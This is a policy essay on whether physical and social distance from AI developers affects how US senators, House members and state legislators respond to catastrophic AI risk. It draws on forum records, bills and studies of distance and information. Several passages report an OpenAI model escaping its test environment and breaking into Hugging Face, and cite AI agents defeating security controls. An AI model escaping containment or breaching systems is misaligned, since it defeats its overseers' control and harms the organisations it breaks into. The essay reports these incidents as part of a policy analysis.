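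More than 65 senators came to the first forum on September 13, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). The guests included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, along with union and civil rights leaders. The hosts kept the press out and did not allow senators to ask questions, which Senator Elizabeth Warren called a "terrible precedent." When Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI, every guest raised a hand. The second forum, in October, lasted three hours, half the time allotted for the first, and drew much less attention.

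The eighth forum, on December 6, was about "doomsday scenarios." Its 17 guests included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent scientists worried about AI, along with senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, venture capitalists, and technology executives. Schumer opened by giving each guest up to thirty seconds to state a p(doom) and a "p(hope)." Russell told Miller that several people gave a p(doom) of zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with money at stake. Russell wasn't a neutral observer, since he had called for a pause in AI development that spring, and his account is hard to check because the forum was closed.

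Miller lists only two senators besides the hosts at any part of the doomsday forum. Five joined the hosts that same day for the forum on national security, where Schumer mentioned China or the Chinese eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words. Some decline in attendance was likely anyway, since the first forum had celebrities and novelty, and congressional aides did fill the room for the doomsday session. Still, hardly any senators went, even though they had an open invitation to hear leading experts discuss human extinction a short walk from their offices.

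### A roadmap and an election

The hosts published their conclusions in May 2024, after hearing from more than 150 experts. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation outside defense. It was far less definite about risk. It encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed industry standards. It asked committees to work out what circumstances "would warrant a requirement" to evaluate models before release. It also asked them to define AGI better, estimate its likelihood and dangers, and then develop a policy on it.

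IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, but most of the civil society groups whose responses appear in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) did not. The AI Now Institute's directors called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted momentum for regulation into a process the industry dominated. If they are right, contact between developers and senators did harm by letting senators look busy. But these critics mostly wanted action on bias, jobs and corporate power, and many would have been unhappy with a law that dealt only with catastrophe.

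Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* that more than 70 senators had attended at least one forum. He handed the work to the committees, because "it's the committees that do the legislating," and hoped for laws by the end of the year. Committees in both chambers approved bills to establish the AI Safety Institute, a small federal body that was designing voluntary standards. But Republicans thought the institute's remit was too broad, and in November Roll Call's *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024) reported that lawmakers might put the bills off until the next session.

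By then Republicans had won the Senate and were on track to hold the House. Axios (2024) pointed out that they had little reason to bargain with Democrats when they could wait a few weeks and write the bills themselves, and called the ambition to regulate AI "all but dead." *Congress May Finally Take on AI in 2025* (Chow, 2024) reports that a measure against deepfake pornography, fake sexual images of real people, nearly passed in 2024. It became law the following year. The images had identifiable victims, and few people openly opposed the measure.

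The forums are the best American example of extensive contact between AI developers and policymakers that produced little legislation. The election explains why the bills stalled, rather than anything senators learned about AI between May and November 2024. But party control can't be the whole explanation, because the Democrats controlled the Senate throughout the year after the first forum and passed no major AI law then either.

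### Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte

The records of two House members who understood AI early allow a closer look at this view. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, together led the House's bipartisan task force on AI. In 2024 both doubted the case for strict rules on frontier models, and in July 2026 both introduced bills to regulate them.

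In 2023 Lieu said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems and called for regulation. A year later he told Politico that being scared was not enough to write a law: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm." Politico linked the waning alarm in Congress to a lobbying campaign by IBM, Meta and their allies, who argued that strict safety rules would help China.

On July 23, 2026, Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down, and let the secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu called the danger "no longer theoretical" in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), and gave two reasons. The first was that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into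 Hugging Face. The second was that when the government decided in June that two Anthropic models were too dangerous, officials had to use an export law meant for other purposes to take them offline.

That almost exactly answers Lieu's 2024 question, since he could now name the harm. In his August op-ed, *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu wrote that he had given an AI agent a new email account because he couldn't predict what it would do with his real one. He also cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems. He doesn't mention his earlier doubts in either the release or the op-ed, so it is an inference that the incidents removed them.

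The timing suggests that the incidents were not the whole reason for the bill. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only two days before Lieu introduced it, and he already had a Republican partner, a poll and several supporting organizations. The bill's text doesn't fit the breach very well either. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." The breach began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu was probably already preparing a bill and used the incidents as an occasion to introduce it, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. He had ranked among the most safety-minded members of Congress in January, months before either incident, so the incidents may have changed his view of what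 could pass more than his beliefs about AI risk.

Obernolte's position has changed less than it appears to have. In April 2024 he called licenses for frontier models "the wrong path," and said AI's dangers did not include "an army of evil robots." The FRONTIER Act, which he introduced with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan on the same day as Lieu's bill, would not require such licenses. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. He could have supported all of that in 2024 without contradicting himself. But his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as meant to protect Americans from "catastrophic risk," and there he does take that risk more seriously than he did in his remark about robots.

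Obernolte's stated reasons are that AI is advancing quickly and that developers need one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws. He and Trahan had already argued for a national standard in June, when they released the Great American AI Act, the long draft from which the FRONTIER Act comes. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity and preemption (federal law overriding state law) among the reasons they gave in an op-ed. The draft appeared soon after Illinois legislators passed their own frontier AI bill, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes the timing as probably no coincidence. Obernolte had also spent months looking for a Democrat to join him, according to LawAI, so the work began well before the Hugging Face breach.

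A political explanation fits this record well. Congress had twice refused in 2025 to block state AI rules, and Obernolte needed Democratic votes to try again. He could offer federal safety rules in return. That gave him a good reason to act on his concern about catastrophe in 2026, whether or not his beliefs had changed. The concern could still be sincere.

### Where the bills went

Lieu and Obernolte both understand AI, but they disagree about who should regulate it, and better evidence about AI would not end that disagreement. In April 2026 they introduced a bill together, a package of more than 20 earlier proposals. When Obernolte's June draft appeared, however, Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue," according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.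 Lieu accepts that federal rules may override weaker state ones, but wants states to remain free to go further. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred new state obligations on audits, incident reports and the disclosure of risks. In November Trahan outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, while Lieu was drafting another bill.

The June draft would have gone to as many as eight committees if it had been filed as one bill, so the sponsors split it up, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House Science Committee approved eleven of the resulting bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had not yet held a hearing on it. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

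Lieu's bill, the Kill Switch Act, went to the Homeland Security Committee. In April 2026, a briefing had shown the committee's members how someone could use AI models with disabled safeguards to plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary," and Representative Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind," according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The briefing clearly alarmed these members, at least briefly, but on November 26 the bill was still in their committee. In their defense, the briefing was about criminals who misuse AI, which a shutdown order to a developer might not prevent, and an election had taken up much of the autumn.

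Some people who know the facts also think the bill is a mistake. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that OpenAI's system had been directed to do something and then did it. He feared that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. A fuller briefing on the breach probably wouldn't change his mind, because he objects to the remedy.

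Congress can act when voters are angry about something. In September, on what members expected to be their last day in Washington before the midterms, the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on the electricity costs of data centers. Nearly two-thirds of Americans were extremely or very concerned about those costs, according to Scripps News' *Congress moves to shield consumers from AI data center power bills*. That same week, more than 100 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson, who has largely deferred to the White House on AI, to keep the House in session until it advanced AI safeguards. This contrast supports the view that politics decides, but less strongly than the vote suggests, because the data center bill only makes state regulators consider a new standard. That is much easier to support than a power to shut down a company's main product.

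### Experiments on informing politicians

Stories about individual members can't show how much information matters, because politicians who seek it out differ from those who don't. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which politicians receive the information.

*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) reports an experiment with the 70-member New Mexico House of Representatives. Before a 2008 vote on the governor's tax rebate plan, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents by telephone and sent half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted.

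So information can change votes on a real bill, but this information was about voters, not about whether the rebate was a good idea. Someone who thinks politics decides would expect politicians to use it. If that view is right, Lieu's 86% poll may do more to persuade his colleagues than his account of the breach.

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, tested the effect of information about policy itself. Randomly chosen members of a state legislature received briefings on particular bills, which increased cosponsorship. This result is harder to explain if legislators simply follow their party and their voters. It also makes it more plausible that ControlAI's meetings in Britain caused some of the signatures that followed. Cosponsoring a bill is easy, though, and party leaders can ignore a bill with many sponsors.

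The largest experiment measured what governments did, not just what officials said they supported. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They found that mayors would pay to learn the results of policy research and changed their beliefs when they heard them. They then told a random group of mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters.

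That is a large effect for a short session, but tax reminders are about as easy as policies get for a mayor. A letter costs almost nothing and brings in money within months. No industry lobbies against it, and the mayor can order it without anyone's vote. AI regulation has rich opponents and needs approval from both chambers of Congress and, normally, the president. If it prevents a catastrophe, nobody will be able to show that it did.

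Suppose, generously, that briefings worked as well on Congress. If 200 of the House's 435 members already supported an AI bill, and briefing the other 235 won over a tenth of them, the bill would have about 223 supporters, five more than a majority of the full House. Information would then have decided the outcome, provided the Speaker allowed a vote, the Senate agreed and the president signed. Briefings could therefore matter a great deal for a bill close to passing, but very little if leaders won't bring the bill to the floor.

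None of these experiments concerned a danger that experts disagree about. ControlAI or a similar group could run one that did by randomly choosing which congressional offices to brief first, then comparing what the members said and which bills they cosponsored.

### Hearing a warning and understanding it

People who blame distance have a good reply to the story of the forums, which is that hearing a warning once, from an interested party, is not the same as understanding it. A senator who went only to the first forum listened to famous executives for a few hours and couldn't ask them anything. The few senators who went to the eighth heard some guests put the chance of doom at zero, at least one put it in double digits, and others decline to give a number. Many of those guests stood to gain or lose from regulation. A senator who understood the warning might push harder against party leaders,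 or at least know which parts of a bill to protect in a negotiation.

Warner's record supports this view a little. He used to work in technology and spoke with OpenAI employees after the Hugging Face breach. But before OpenAI disclosed the breach, he had already proposed making companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

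This reply fits Lieu and Obernolte less well, because they understood the technology in 2024 and still held back. Lieu was asking for information, but living next door to OpenAI would not have given him the kind he wanted. He wanted an example of a specific harm, and developers in San Francisco mostly had arguments and forecasts at the time. He would have heard those forecasts more often, but it was another two years before a frontier model escaped a test and broke into another company.

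## Does physical distance weaken the flow of information?

Nobody appears to have measured how much the distance between San Francisco and Washington reduces what policymakers know about AI. Researchers might have compared the periods before and after United's first nonstop flight from San Francisco to Reagan National in 2012, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then. The best evidence comes from studies of voters and their state capitals, scientists in different cities, company headquarters and their factories, and legislators who work in the same building. People in these settings usually have some choice about how close they are to one another, so those who end up close may already have had more in common. Only studies that account for this are worth relying on.

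### Isolated state capitals

Albany, Sacramento and Tallahassee are some distance from where most people in their states live. In *Isolated Capital Cities, Accountability and Corruption*, Campante and Do (2014) asked whether states like these are more corrupt. For each of the 48 mainland states, they averaged the logarithm of each county's distance from the state house, weighting counties by population. Because of the logarithm, moving someone from 10 miles away to 20 counts as much as moving them from 100 to 200. They scaled the measure from 0, where everyone lives beside the state house, to 1, where everyone lives as far from it as possible.

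The study measured corruption by the number of people convicted of it in federal courts between 1976 and 2002, relative to the state's population. States with more isolated capitals had more convictions. Among otherwise similar states, those with capitals one standard deviation more isolated (roughly the typical gap between a state and the average) had about three-quarters of a standard deviation more corruption. Carson City, Nevada, became more isolated by about one standard deviation between 1920 and 2000.

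This correlation alone doesn't show that isolation causes corruption, because corrupt politicians might have chosen a remote capital, or corruption might have driven people and businesses away from the capital. Campante and Do needed something that affected how isolated a capital was but was unrelated to corruption, so they used each state's centroid, the geographic center of its territory.

When Americans chose their capitals, travel was slow and many people wanted the government to be equally easy for everyone to reach. James Madison wanted the federal capital at "that spot which will be least removed from every part of the empire," as Campante and Do (2013) note in an earlier version of the paper. Many state capitals are therefore near the middle of their states. Suppose two states have the same shape and a central capital, but most people live around the middle of one and along the coast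 of the other. The second state's capital is isolated because of geography, regardless of what its politicians are like.

Campante and Do used the population's average distance from the centroid to predict how isolated each capital would be, then compared corruption with the predicted isolation. The estimated effect was about two-thirds larger than in the simple comparison. Because the capital might have attracted people over the years, they also predicted isolation using the location of good farmland relative to the centroid. The resulting estimates were similar but less precise.

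Distance from the seat of government seems to be what matters. States whose people live far from the geographic center might be harder to govern wherever the capital is, and with only 48 states, nobody can rule this out completely. But these states did not differ noticeably from the others in latitude, date of statehood or several other features that predate modern politics. The isolation of a state's largest city had no separate connection with corruption, and the isolation of its capital had none with federal drug cases.

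### What people far from the capital know

To look for the reason, Campante and Do searched the archives of 436 newspapers from 2008 and 2009 for governors' names and phrases such as "state budget." They found that papers whose readers lived nearer the capital covered state politics more. Campante wrote in a later summary that, adjusting for the papers' size, the Albany Times Union was more than twice as likely as the New York Times to mention the governor of New York. The evidence is weaker for whole states than for individual newspapers, because the state-level result depends partly on whether the sample includes South Dakota and Delaware.

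Voters follow the same pattern. In a 1998 survey in California, Georgia and Illinois, 66% of respondents could name at least one candidate for governor. Respondents who lived almost three times as far from their state capital as otherwise similar people were about 8 percentage points less likely to name one. Yet people far from the capital were just as interested in public affairs in general.

In elections for governor between 1990 and 2012, doubling a county's distance from the state capital also lowered turnout by around 1.5 percentage points, from an average of about 45%. The effect was strongest in years with no federal election and nearly vanished in presidential election years.

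That last result is a reason to be cautious about applying any of this to Washington, because people far away do pay attention to national politics. The information also flows in the opposite direction. Campante and Do studied how well citizens can watch their government, whereas the question about AI is how well a government can watch an industry. Both depend on people giving less attention to things that happen far away. But a voter in a distant county has little reason to follow the state budget, while a senator on a committee that oversees technology has to follow AI as part of the job.

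### Does isolation protect against capture?

The study is more directly relevant to the fear of capture. Many early Americans wanted central capitals, but they also wanted to keep political power away from commercial centers so that rich interests could not easily control the government. If they were right, isolated capitals should be less corrupt and attract less political money. Campante and Do call this the "capture view" and test it against their own "accountability view," in which isolation lets politicians escape notice.

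The results go against the capture view. Isolated capitals were more corrupt, and an increase of one standard deviation in isolation was associated with about 30% more in contributions to state campaigns. The link with contributions held after controlling for how much each state's residents gave to presidential candidates. It also held with the centroid method, but not with the version based on farmland.

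Campante and Do used contributions from the real estate industry, which operates everywhere, to test whether distant donors were simply paying more to be heard. People and firms near the capital gave more than those farther away, but only in states where the capital was relatively isolated. The most likely explanation is that distance discourages voters and journalists more than it discourages people with a financial interest in what the government does, so those who stay close face less competition.

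Campaign contributions are only one route to capture. The study can't detect a company that gains influence by being the only source of expertise, which is the subtler worry about AI. Still, the study weakens the hope that 2,400 miles will protect Washington from AI developers or filter out their opinions. The developers can afford lobbyists and a Washington office, which most of their critics can't, so distance may filter out the critics instead.

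### Cheaper flights and faster flights

Airlines provide a cleaner test, because a new route makes two places closer in time or money without moving anyone.

Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020), in *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, studied 758 pairs of American chemistry professors who lived at least 200 miles apart and wrote at least one paper together. Between 1994 and 2011, the low-cost carrier Southwest Airlines began flying between airports near each pair's universities. When Southwest entered a route, fares fell by 17 to 19%, while the distance flown and the number of direct flights hardly changed. Catalini and colleagues compared each pair's joint papers before and after Southwest's entry with those of pairs whose route it had not yet entered.

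Joint papers increased by about two-thirds, with a plausible range of 30% to 110%. The average pair wrote only about 0.1 papers together each year, so the increase amounts to roughly one more paper per pair every 15 years.

Collaboration increased only after the flights began, which suggests that Southwest wasn't just following universities that were already collaborating more. Catalini and colleagues found no effect when they assigned made-up starting dates to the pairs of universities, or among 171 other pairs whose route Southwest abandoned within two years. Joint papers by mathematicians, who don't need to share laboratory equipment, also rose by a little over a quarter.

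Cheap flights most helped pairs of scientists who published together both before and after the route opened, though they also seem to have started some new partnerships. Productive scientists with weaker colleagues at their own institutions benefited especially. Officials in Washington are in a similar position because few people nearby train frontier models.

Airfare is unlikely to stop anyone at OpenAI from visiting Congress, so travel time is the better comparison. *Proximity and Investment* (Giroud, 2013) calculated the fastest trip between American companies' headquarters and their factories from 1977 to 2005, including the drive to the airport and any layovers. New airline routes shortened the trip for 10,533 factories. For example, a Boston manager with a factory in Memphis had to change planes in Atlanta until 1986, when Northwest Airlines opened a hub in Memphis and began flying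 there directly from Boston.

After a route like this opened, the company invested 8 to 9% more in the factory, or a little over $200,000 in 1997 dollars. The factory also became 1.3 to 1.4% more productive, meaning it produced more from the same labor, materials and equipment. Neither effect was statistically significant unless the new route saved at least two hours on a round trip.

An economic boom in Memphis could have attracted both the airline and the investment. Giroud therefore accounted for changes at other factories in the same area and at the same company's factories elsewhere. He also separately examined trips where only a distant leg of the journey had changed. A factory in Little Rock, for instance, became easier to reach from Boston because of the new flight to Memphis, though Little Rock's own airport had not changed. The results were similar. Investment did not rise until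 six to twelve months after the route opened, and productivity rose later still, roughly as one would expect if managers had to visit and learn something first.

The effect was larger at companies whose headquarters staff were short of time. This is probably the study's most relevant finding for AI, because senior researchers and members of Congress have very little spare time. A round trip between San Francisco and Washington takes nearly 11 hours in the air, so someone with a full calendar will make the trip for a hearing but not for an informal conversation.

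### Can remote contact replace a visit?

A video call avoids those 11 hours of travel. Giroud found that shorter trips mattered more in the earlier years of his data, when companies had no internet or video conferencing, or only primitive versions. That suggests managers could later learn online some of what they used to learn by visiting.

Catalini and colleagues, by contrast, argue that online contact often makes meeting in person more valuable, because people who can work together remotely gain more from finding a good partner and learning to trust them. The scientists they studied had email for most of the period and still responded strongly to cheaper flights.

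The two findings are compatible if remote contact is better at maintaining a relationship than at starting one. Executives at headquarters already know their factory manager and mostly need regular news, while a chemist has to decide whether a stranger's ideas are worth a year of work. By this reasoning, a phone call is enough for a senator's aide who already trusts an engineer, but an unknown engineer would find it hard to start a relationship by calling to say that AI may kill everyone.

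However, Giroud's data end in 2005 and the chemists' in 2012, well before the pandemic made video meetings routine, so distance may matter less now than either study suggests.

### Neighbors in a legislature

Distance varies even among people who work in the same building, and two legislatures happen to assign places in a way that helps researchers study its effects.

New members of the US House of Representatives choose their offices by lottery. Members with the same seniority draw numbers and pick their suites in that order, according to the Architect of the Capitol, the agency that looks after the buildings. Luck therefore partly decides who works near whom. Rogowski and Sinclair (2012) used this lottery to study eight Congresses, beginning in 1997, in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Social Interaction with Endogenous Networks*. They compared members with offices in the same building,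 on the same floor or in the same wing with members whose offices were not. They found no evidence that nearby members voted alike more often or sponsored more of the same bills.

In the European Parliament, most members of the larger party groups sit in alphabetical order. *Peer Effects in Legislative Voting* (Harmon, Fisman and Kamenica, 2018) used this rule to study more than three million votes cast between 2006 and 2010. Because members with similar names may come from the same country, the study controlled for name similarity. Two members of the same party group normally voted differently 8.55% of the time. Sitting side by side reduced this by 0.6 percentage points, or about 7%. That is roughly a tenth of the effect of coming from the same country.

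Among party leaders, who don't sit alphabetically, having names close together in the alphabet made no difference to voting, which is good evidence that seating caused the effect. The influence also lasted. The Parliament has different seating plans in Brussels and Strasbourg, and members who had been neighbors in one city disagreed less in the other, even when they sat apart there.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the House estimates are imprecise. Rogowski and Sinclair estimated that sharing a building raised agreement by about 4% in the first 150 votes of a term, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. On the same scale, the European effect is less than 1%, which is too small for the House study to have detected. Harmon and colleagues point out that the House study can't even rule out that having nearby offices affects bill sponsorship more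 than belonging to the same party does.

The studies also measured different kinds of proximity. In Europe, the effect was limited to immediate neighbors. Members two seats apart were no more alike than those at opposite ends of a row, so sharing an office building with a few hundred other people would probably have little effect.

In the European party groups that don't seat members alphabetically, neighbors disagreed 3 percentage points less often, five times the effect found under alphabetical seating. Much of that gap probably comes from like-minded people sitting together. Similarly, if officials who meet AI executives tend to agree with them, that agreement probably overstates how much the meetings influenced them.

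Sitting together also had the most effect on people who already had something in common. It reduced disagreement by more than a full point when both members came from the same country or both were women. Social distance may therefore limit the effect of physical closeness. An engineer and a lawyer seated together at a dinner in Washington may influence each other less than two lawyers would.

### When the neighbor comes from an interest group

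*Reverse Revolving Doors* (Alquézar-Yus and Amer-Mestre, 2024), which also studies the European Parliament, is the closest thing to a study of an industry informing lawmakers. It uses the alphabetical seating to test whether members who had previously worked for an interest group influenced the people beside them. About 28% of the members elected between 2004 and 2019 had done so, for groups ranging from regional charities to lobbying firms.

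Members who came from interest groups had more influence on their neighbors than average members did, but only on subjects their old employers cared about. On those votes, their neighbors were 2.4% more likely to vote the same way as them than someone who sat beside an average member, and abstained 9% less often. They had no special influence on other votes, so charm can't be the only explanation. They probably know more about those subjects, or care more about them, and either would help someone who wanted to warn colleagues about AI.

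The influence faded quickly, unlike the more general effect of sitting together. Perhaps the neighbors learned to discount the views of a colleague with an obvious interest, although the study doesn't establish this. The influence also came from groups that spent little on lobbying. A small AI safety charity might therefore gain more than Meta would from having a former employee in a legislature, since Meta has many other ways to reach legislators.

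### From chemists and factories to AI

None of these studies is about an industry warning a government of a danger. The chemists wanted to work together, and a headquarters owns its factory and can demand to see the accounts. A government often can't do that with an AI company. Being closer to Australia would not have made OpenAI tell the government about the Medicare breach any sooner.

Closeness also had different effects in different studies. The factories became more productive, so their managers had presumably learned something true and useful. The seating studies show only that neighbors voted more alike, which could reflect either learning or persistent pressure. An official who spent a year among AI developers might come back better informed, or might just have adopted their opinions. People who regard alarm about AI as a local belief would expect the latter, and this research doesn't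 prove them wrong.

Distance probably matters more for understanding a warning than for hearing one. Judging whether a strange test result is a bug or an early sign of danger takes experience that is hard to write down. Catalini and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people still rely on face-to-face meetings to pass on this kind of knowledge.

Putting people in the same place may not be enough, though. In one experiment that Catalini and colleagues describe, a 90-minute session in which researchers told one another about their work made them 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. Even colleagues at a single institution can apparently fail to find the right partner until somebody introduces them. An AI lab that moved from San Francisco to Washington could have no more contact with Congress than before, unless someone arranged for its engineers to meet the people who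 write the laws.

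## Do governments nearer to AI developers pay more attention to the risk?

Some of the other governments that have had to assess catastrophic AI risk are much closer to the companies than Washington is. Google DeepMind's headquarters are about two miles from the British Parliament, and Sacramento, California's capital, is about 75 miles from San Francisco. If distance makes the risk harder to see, governments like these should have noticed it sooner, or done more about it, than governments farther away.

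| Capital | Nearest frontier developer | Personal ties | Action on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento | OpenAI and Anthropic, 75 miles | A state senator went to AI workers' dinners | Bill vetoed, 2024; transparency law, 2025; audit laws, 2026 |
| Albany | Headquarters in San Francisco, 2,500 miles | A legislator was a software engineer | Transparency law, 2025 |
| London | Google DeepMind, 2 miles | Prime minister met company heads, 2023 | Summit and testing institute, 2023 |
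| Brussels | Mistral in Paris, 165 miles | No comparable tie | AI Act agreed, 2023; in force, 2024 |
| Paris | Mistral, in the city | A former minister advised Mistral | Pressed for looser EU rules, 2023 |
| Beijing | Moonshot AI and Z.ai, in the city | Scientists advise leaders; a founder met Xi | Loss of control in safety framework, 2024; rules for agents, 2026 |

Mistral and the Beijing companies are frontier developers only by a generous definition, since their models trail the best American ones. The last column mostly lists events that are easy to date, so it misses officials who worried about the risk but did nothing.

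### Dinners in San Francisco

Scott Wiener, who represented San Francisco in the California Senate, learned about AI risk from people who were building AI. People who blame policymakers' inattention on their distance from developers think politicians should learn about the risk in much this way. Wiener said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) that people he respected and trusted, including AI lab employees and startup founders, asked him to talk about AI safety. He then went to a series of dinners and salons where they told him what they were building and what worried them about it. They thought the public was relying too much on promises that the labs could break. Wiener said the first version of his bill, SB 1047, came out of those conversations.

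Living near the labs also gave Wiener a political reason to care. Lab employees were his constituents, and some stopped him on the street to thank him. He admitted that AI mattered less to most San Franciscans than housing or health care, but few other legislators would have received such thanks.

This is Wiener's own account, given a year after the fight over the bill. He is an unusually busy legislator who has taken on housing, transit and homelessness, so another senator might have attended the same dinners without writing a bill. Still, of four colleagues he named as knowledgeable about AI, three came from districts in or near the Bay Area. That is consistent with nearness helping, though he may just know legislators from nearby districts best.

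Critics said that Wiener had been too insular and had listened to only one side of the safety debate. If alarm about AI is a local belief, a series of dinners with alarmed people is a poor way to test it. Wiener replied that he had published an outline of the bill in 2023 and texted the link to venture capitalists and technology executives, including some he expected to dislike it. Hardly anyone answered, which suggests that technology investors can also overlook a nearby warning when they are busy. By his account, the bill drew almost no response for about three months after he introduced it in February 2024, until some popular accounts on X noticed it and reacted furiously.

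### A veto, then a weaker law

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Developers that didn't could have been sued. The state Senate passed the bill 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

KQED's *Can California Still Lead on AI Regulation Following Newsom's Veto* described prominent technology leaders on both sides of the bill, which split California's AI industry. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic said, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs publicly supported it. State officials therefore heard the employees' fears at the same time as objections from some of their employers.

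San Francisco's politicians also disagreed. Nancy Pelosi, who represented most of the city in Congress, and London Breed, the mayor, both opposed the bill. Both had at least as much contact with the technology industry as Wiener did. The three may have listened to different people or given different weight to the local economy.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting. That is a reasonable objection, but Newsom also governed a state that depended heavily on the companies. His later order on AI, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), states that California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. Voters don't seem to have demanded the veto.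 Wiener cited polls, one of them run jointly by supporters and opponents, in which close to 80% of Californians backed the bill, with even higher support among technology workers. One of his interviewers doubted that polls on such an unfamiliar subject mean much.

Newsom then appointed a group of experts, and Wiener tried again with SB 53. He began with the least disputed parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, and added more after the experts reported. Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law. SB 53 requires companies to disclose their safety policies but doesn't dictate what the policies contain. A company can comply by admitting that it has none, though Wiener is counting on embarrassment to prevent that.

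Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It gives companies 15 days to report serious safety incidents and sets penalties of up to $1 million, according to Hindustan Times. The law did not cover the first famous incident after it took effect, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, because the breach began during an evaluation designed to provoke bad behavior.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, with sponsors both from the East Bay, across the water from San Francisco. The laws set standards for people who audit AI companies. They don't require companies to be audited, though an audit may reduce a company's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both laws.

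Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up the audit system. He also asked for expert advice by November 16 on stationing auditors inside the labs and requiring a "kill switch." This revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order cites recent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and cases of AI agents defeating security controls. Newsom was governing from Sacramento, 75 miles from San Francisco, both when he vetoed the bill in 2024 and when he issued the order in 2026, so these incidents explain his change of position better than nearness does.

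### Albany

New York passed a law on catastrophic AI risk, although Albany, the state capital, is slightly farther from San Francisco than Washington is. The large AI companies have offices in New York City, about 140 miles down the Hudson River from Albany, but none of the leading American developers has its headquarters there.

The RAISE Act began with State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and spent four years at the data analytics company Palantir, according to City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York's AI regulations* (2025). FOSI's *Alex Bores* describes him as the only New York Democrat in elected office with a computer science degree. He could follow the technical argument without needing a lab employee to explain it.

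Bores's case for the bill was mainly about competition. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he argued that even a well-intentioned company comes under pressure to skip safety steps when its rivals skip them. He thought minimum standards would remove that pressure, as New York's cybersecurity rules already had. An official can accept this argument without a firm opinion on when AGI will arrive. Bores and Gounardes also worried about catastrophe, and New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* mentions biological attacks and society losing control of AI.

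New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The version it passed would have required large developers to publish safety plans and banned the release of models that posed a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, according to Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after changes that brought it close to California's law. Companies must publish how they manage frontier risks and report incidents to the state, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). New York's law has a faster reporting deadline and larger fines than California's. Hindustan Times reports that both states would have gone further without opposition from groups such as Leading the Future, the super PAC network that later helped defeat Bores's campaign for Congress.

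Albany is the best evidence among these cases that social distance from developers matters more than physical distance. But New York did not act independently of California. Wiener said he worked with legislators from New York, and SB 1047 had been public for more than a year when New York's legislature voted. A government can copy an idea from another that is closer to developers, so only the first government needs contact with them.

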